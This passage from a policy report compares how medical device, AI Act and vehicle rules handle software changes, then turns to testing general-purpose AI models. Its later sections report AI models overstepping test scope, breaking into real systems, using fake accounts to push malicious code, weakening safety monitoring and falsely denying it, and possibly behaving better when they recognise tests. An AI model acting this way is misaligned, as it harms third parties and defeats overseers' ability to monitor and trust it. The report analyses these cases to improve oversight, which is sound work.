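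Freezing a system keeps the version in service identical to the approved one, but does not protect it against changes in its surroundings. The Epic sepsis model, for example, became a problem because it stayed the same when COVID-19 arrived. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) therefore suggests asking applicants how they will detect "data drift" and drops in performance after deployment. Freezing also delays fixes when developers discover a fault, because the old version stays in service until the new one is approved.

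### Approving changes in advance

US law allows a regulator to approve some future changes together with the product. A medical device maker generally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker to skip that review if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised.

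FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI-enabled device into three parts:

1. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and the performance it expects from them.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results that the update must achieve.
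3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep those risks under control.

The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

One of the agency's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. The description of modifications states that aim, and the protocol specifies the data and the pass marks. The impact assessment would have to address the risk that reducing false alarms also makes the software miss some emergencies. If a retrained version passes the tests, the maker can release it without another application.

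If the maker then finds that the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, the maker has to apply to the FDA before adding that claim, because the plan did not include it. This is true even if the prediction would be very useful to doctors. A maker that releases a version that failed the planned tests is departing from the plan and may be breaking the law.

The guidance also covers updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Unlike EASA, the FDA is willing in principle to authorise devices that learn in use, but the plan must describe the changes in advance, and each change must follow the authorised protocol, including its tests. The two agencies also face different risks, because hospital staff can usually look after a patient while an alarm is switched off, whereas a pilot may need a flight system to work without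 interruption.

A pass mark is less reliable if a maker can keep trying. Suppose a retrained version is worse than the current one but has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the maker tests 20 such versions with independent results, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The FDA asks makers to keep test data separate from training data, and generally to collect the two at different sites. This prevents a model from passing because it was trained on the test data, but a maker could still get a worse version through by testing many. The protocol would also need to limit how often the maker can reuse the same test data.

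The law limits how far small changes can add up. A maker that seeks clearance by comparing its new device with one that has a plan must use the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made later under the plan. A modified version can become the basis for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

Few makers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues on 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers found that 72% of the plans reported all four recommended elements, which are the three parts above and a way of notifying users.

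Elements missing from the public documents may still have been in the plans themselves, because makers can leave out trade secrets. Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, and thought makers faced barriers nobody had yet identified. Timing may partly explain the low uptake, since the FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024. Some makers may also have had no major changes planned.

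Users may not notice an update even if the maker announces it, since a doctor who has used a device for a year has little reason to reread its instructions. Among the plans that described how users would learn of updates, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, and 33% used a message in the software itself.

### Reassessing after a substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification", even if the same customer continues to use it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system has gone on sale or into use that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose.

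For software that ranks job applicants, fixing a display error would not count as a substantial modification. Adapting the software to choose which employees to dismiss probably would, because that is a different purpose. Retraining it on applicants from another country is harder to classify, because it would depend on whether the provider had planned for this and whether the software still met the requirements, for example on accuracy.

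The Act also lets providers of systems that continue to learn in use plan changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Article 15(4) requires these providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, if hiring software favours graduates of one university and then learns from the records of successful employees, most of those employees will come from that university, and the data will seem to confirm the preference.

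These rules were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as lifts that other EU safety laws already cover.

Providers will assess most stand-alone systems themselves, so the company that would have to pay for a new assessment will usually be the first to judge whether a change is substantial. It might also split a large change into several steps, none of which seems to affect compliance. The Act generally covers systems already in use before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. This spares providers from reassessing every old system at once, but also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

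The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, which must take its requirements into account. For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 sets the rules on software updates, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages updates. Before each update, it must check and record whether the new software affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If so, the manufacturer must ask the approval authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Approved software carries an identification number so inspectors can check which version a car has.

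The regulation also requires the car to verify that an update is genuine and to have enough power to complete it. If the update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. These steps prevent tampering and half-installed software, but a car can correctly install an approved update that makes it drive worse. The regulation does not specify how many test miles a new version needs before release, so the authority still has to judge how much of the evidence for the old version applies to the new one.

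In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and generally do not need federal approval for an update, so they can make repairs quickly. For example, on the same day that one of its cars entered floodwater, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive. But regulators may learn only from later incidents that a repair has not worked, as may have happened with Waymo's update to how its cars respond to school buses.

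### Monitoring in use

Under all of these approaches, someone has to notice when a system's performance declines. A hospital can easily detect a sudden rise in alerts by counting them, but a fall in accuracy is harder to detect because staff need to find out which patients were actually ill, including those the software missed.

Suppose a sepsis model has been detecting 80% of cases, and this falls to 70%. A hospital would need to review about 110 cases of sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, if it accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 10 cases a month, that would take 11 months. Combining data from many hospitals would be faster, but the combined figure could hide a decline at a single hospital, such as one that had just changed its record-keeping software.

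The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has ordered the FDA to say whether it needs new powers to monitor AI-enabled devices after deployment. In September 2025, the agency also asked for public comments on how to measure the devices' performance in real use. Some people want the FDA to have new powers, while others think its existing ones are enough. The FDA can already exempt certain types of device from review before sale, and it has considered doing so for several kinds of AI radiology software. Without that review, patients would depend even more on monitoring to reveal unsafe software.

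There also has to be a safe way to respond when monitoring reveals a problem. If a new version of a car's software causes problems, the company can often go back to the previous one. Restoring an earlier version would not have helped with the sepsis model, because the patients had changed while the software stayed the same. The University of Michigan's hospital could turn the alerts off because its doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves.

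## Testing general-purpose AI models that keep changing

A sepsis model can keep a single purpose through many updates, so its testers know which cases to collect. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed list of uses. One customer may use it to summarise a lease and another to write software for a water pump. The developer therefore can't say very precisely what use and environment a safety case would cover.

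### The tested model and the one in use

Developers and customers also add to these models after release. They connect them to tools such as email and payment systems, give them a memory of past conversations, write standing instructions for them, or fine-tune them by training them further on new examples. If a model in a chat window gives the wrong account number, the user may notice the error in time, but a model that can make payments may already have sent the money.

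Like driving conditions, an AI model's tools, instructions and memories can combine in far too many ways to test them all. Twenty optional tools alone allow about a million combinations (2^20).

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it fully answered rose from around 5% to around 30%. Newer models may be less affected, but a customer who fine-tunes a model can't assume that the developer's safety test results still apply.

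Testers may also remove safeguards that are in place for customers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it look for hidden data in a simulated network. The testers gave the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

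Something went wrong in 9 of the 43 runs, or 21%, so a tester who ran the exercise once would have had about a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The 21% is not an estimate of how often this would happen to customers, who have safeguards and mostly ask for other things.

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed some tests that also had internet access, including the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

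Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in any number of tests may not carry over to ordinary use. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because they recognised the tests or because their training had improved.

### Right once and right every time

A developer who knows exactly how a model will be used still has to test its consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models did very well on a single try, but less well when they had to be right every time.

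| What counted as success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| A correct answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in several tries | 100% |
| Success every time, across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

A score from one try per question cannot show whether a model's errors are confined to certain questions or could occur on any of them. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. The first always fails on the same 3% of questions. The second has a 3% chance of failing on any question, so its chance of answering the same question correctly every time is about 89% over four tries (0.97^4) and about 5% over 100. A company could avoid using the first model for the questions it fails, but it would have to check every important answer from the second.

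The best models succeeded at least once on every task family, so their errors were mostly lapses on tasks they could do. Testers would see few of these lapses if they asked each question once. Single-try tests can also miss dangerous abilities. A model that writes working attack code once in 50 tries has a 98% chance of passing such a test, but an attacker can keep trying.

The 86% is not a general estimate of reliability, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, which favors difficult cases. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less to someone who uses a model only for text. The exam also left out tool use and long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil the rest.

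### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most capable models now write documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low.

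Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

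A safety conclusion that relies on a model's limited capabilities has to be reassessed as models improve. By the time METR published its review on October 20, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The argument also needs an upper limit on what a model can do, which testers are finding harder to establish. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not set such a limit from the results. Based partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic, it still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

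Pre-release evaluations can also be narrow. METR (2026) evaluated whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks and 10 business days of access. It did not assess alignment.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is approval by similarity, and it has the weakness that the 737 MAX exposed, because it depends on someone noticing when the new version no longer resembles the old one.

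For the October review, the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would now get access similar to an employee's.

METR had better access, but outsiders could not check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as Dutch drivers have to trust the RDW's sealed review of Tesla.

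### OpenAI's incident reports

Failures in use can reveal problems that tests miss. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

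Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that OpenAI and Meta have both disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would come too late to prevent these incidents, which happened during testing.

On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

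These cases are useful for finding hazards to add to future tests, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Nineteen failures would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might not be in a billion. A company that publishes 19 cases may also be safer than one that publishes none, because it may be looking harder. If agents can weaken the monitoring, a period with no recorded cases may only mean that nobody could see the failures.

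### What triggers a new assessment

The European Union has the more detailed rules on when a developer must reassess a model. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable, normally by the time they release the model.

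The developer must update this report when it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, new kinds of use and serious incidents. If the reason is a change the developer is making, the developer must finish the reassessment before releasing that change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The Act's "substantial modification" rule for high-risk systems has no such timetable.

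Changes that customers make are harder to catch. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning of the kind Qi and colleagues did uses far less. The original developer is supposed to consider how customers might use its model, but may never learn what a particular customer has done.

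The code generally calls for outside evaluators too, but makes an exception for models that are about as safe as one already assessed. No one has to approve the report before release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover incidents during testing because of its exemption for research.

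President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord creates no legal requirements, but it calls for internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

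| Arrangement | Who assesses | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, often with outside evaluators | A new model, a material change in the model or its use, a serious incident, or six months for the most capable models |
| White House accord | The company's own team and an outside auditor | No particular event in Mascellino's account |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The federal government, if the developer agrees | A planned public release of a highly advanced model |

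The accord's promise of monitoring during deployment could still lead companies to reassess a model after it changes. Reuters reports that the six companies have until December 31 to set up their internal teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could specify when a new audit is needed.

The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. If those controls do not cover a particular hazard, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee could all miss it, just as the checks that relied on one certificate missed a hazard at Grenfell Tower.

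Under the June order, the government can examine a model's national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday. The details are not public. In a September letter posted by the US advocacy group ARI (2026), campaigners asked the president to publish the framework.

### Flexible rules or outside approval

Developers have a practical case for flexible rules. Tests for these models go out of date quickly, as METR found with its 38 tasks, so a law that named particular tests might soon require the wrong ones. If every change needed approval, even fixes for dangerous faults would have to wait. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the need for flexibility to defend changes to the company's safety policy. The new policy dropped commitments to slow or stop development, whatever competitors did, if the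 company could not show that the risks were under control.

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the US administration also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Critics see the dropped commitments as evidence against this approach, because a company that writes its own rules can relax them when they become expensive. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

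METR's work illustrates the critics' point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this view but could not require Anthropic to act on it, whereas an aviation regulator with the same doubt could withhold a certificate.

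But a regulator also needs something reliable to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims an auditor could verify. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop better standards. Until they do, official approval might mainly reassure people.

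Regulators in other fields have dealt with weak evidence by limiting what a system may do, as EASA did with machine learning in aircraft. An AI regulator could keep a model away from power grids or payment systems until there was better evidence. This would be easier to enforce than a general finding of safety, but it would rule out some of the uses that make these models valuable.

The two sides partly agree. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. They disagree more about who should have to prove what. The Next Web reports that under a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that its design meets the requirements. When the evidence is too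 weak to establish either safety or danger, the draft bill would let the model go ahead, while an aviation-style rule would stop it.
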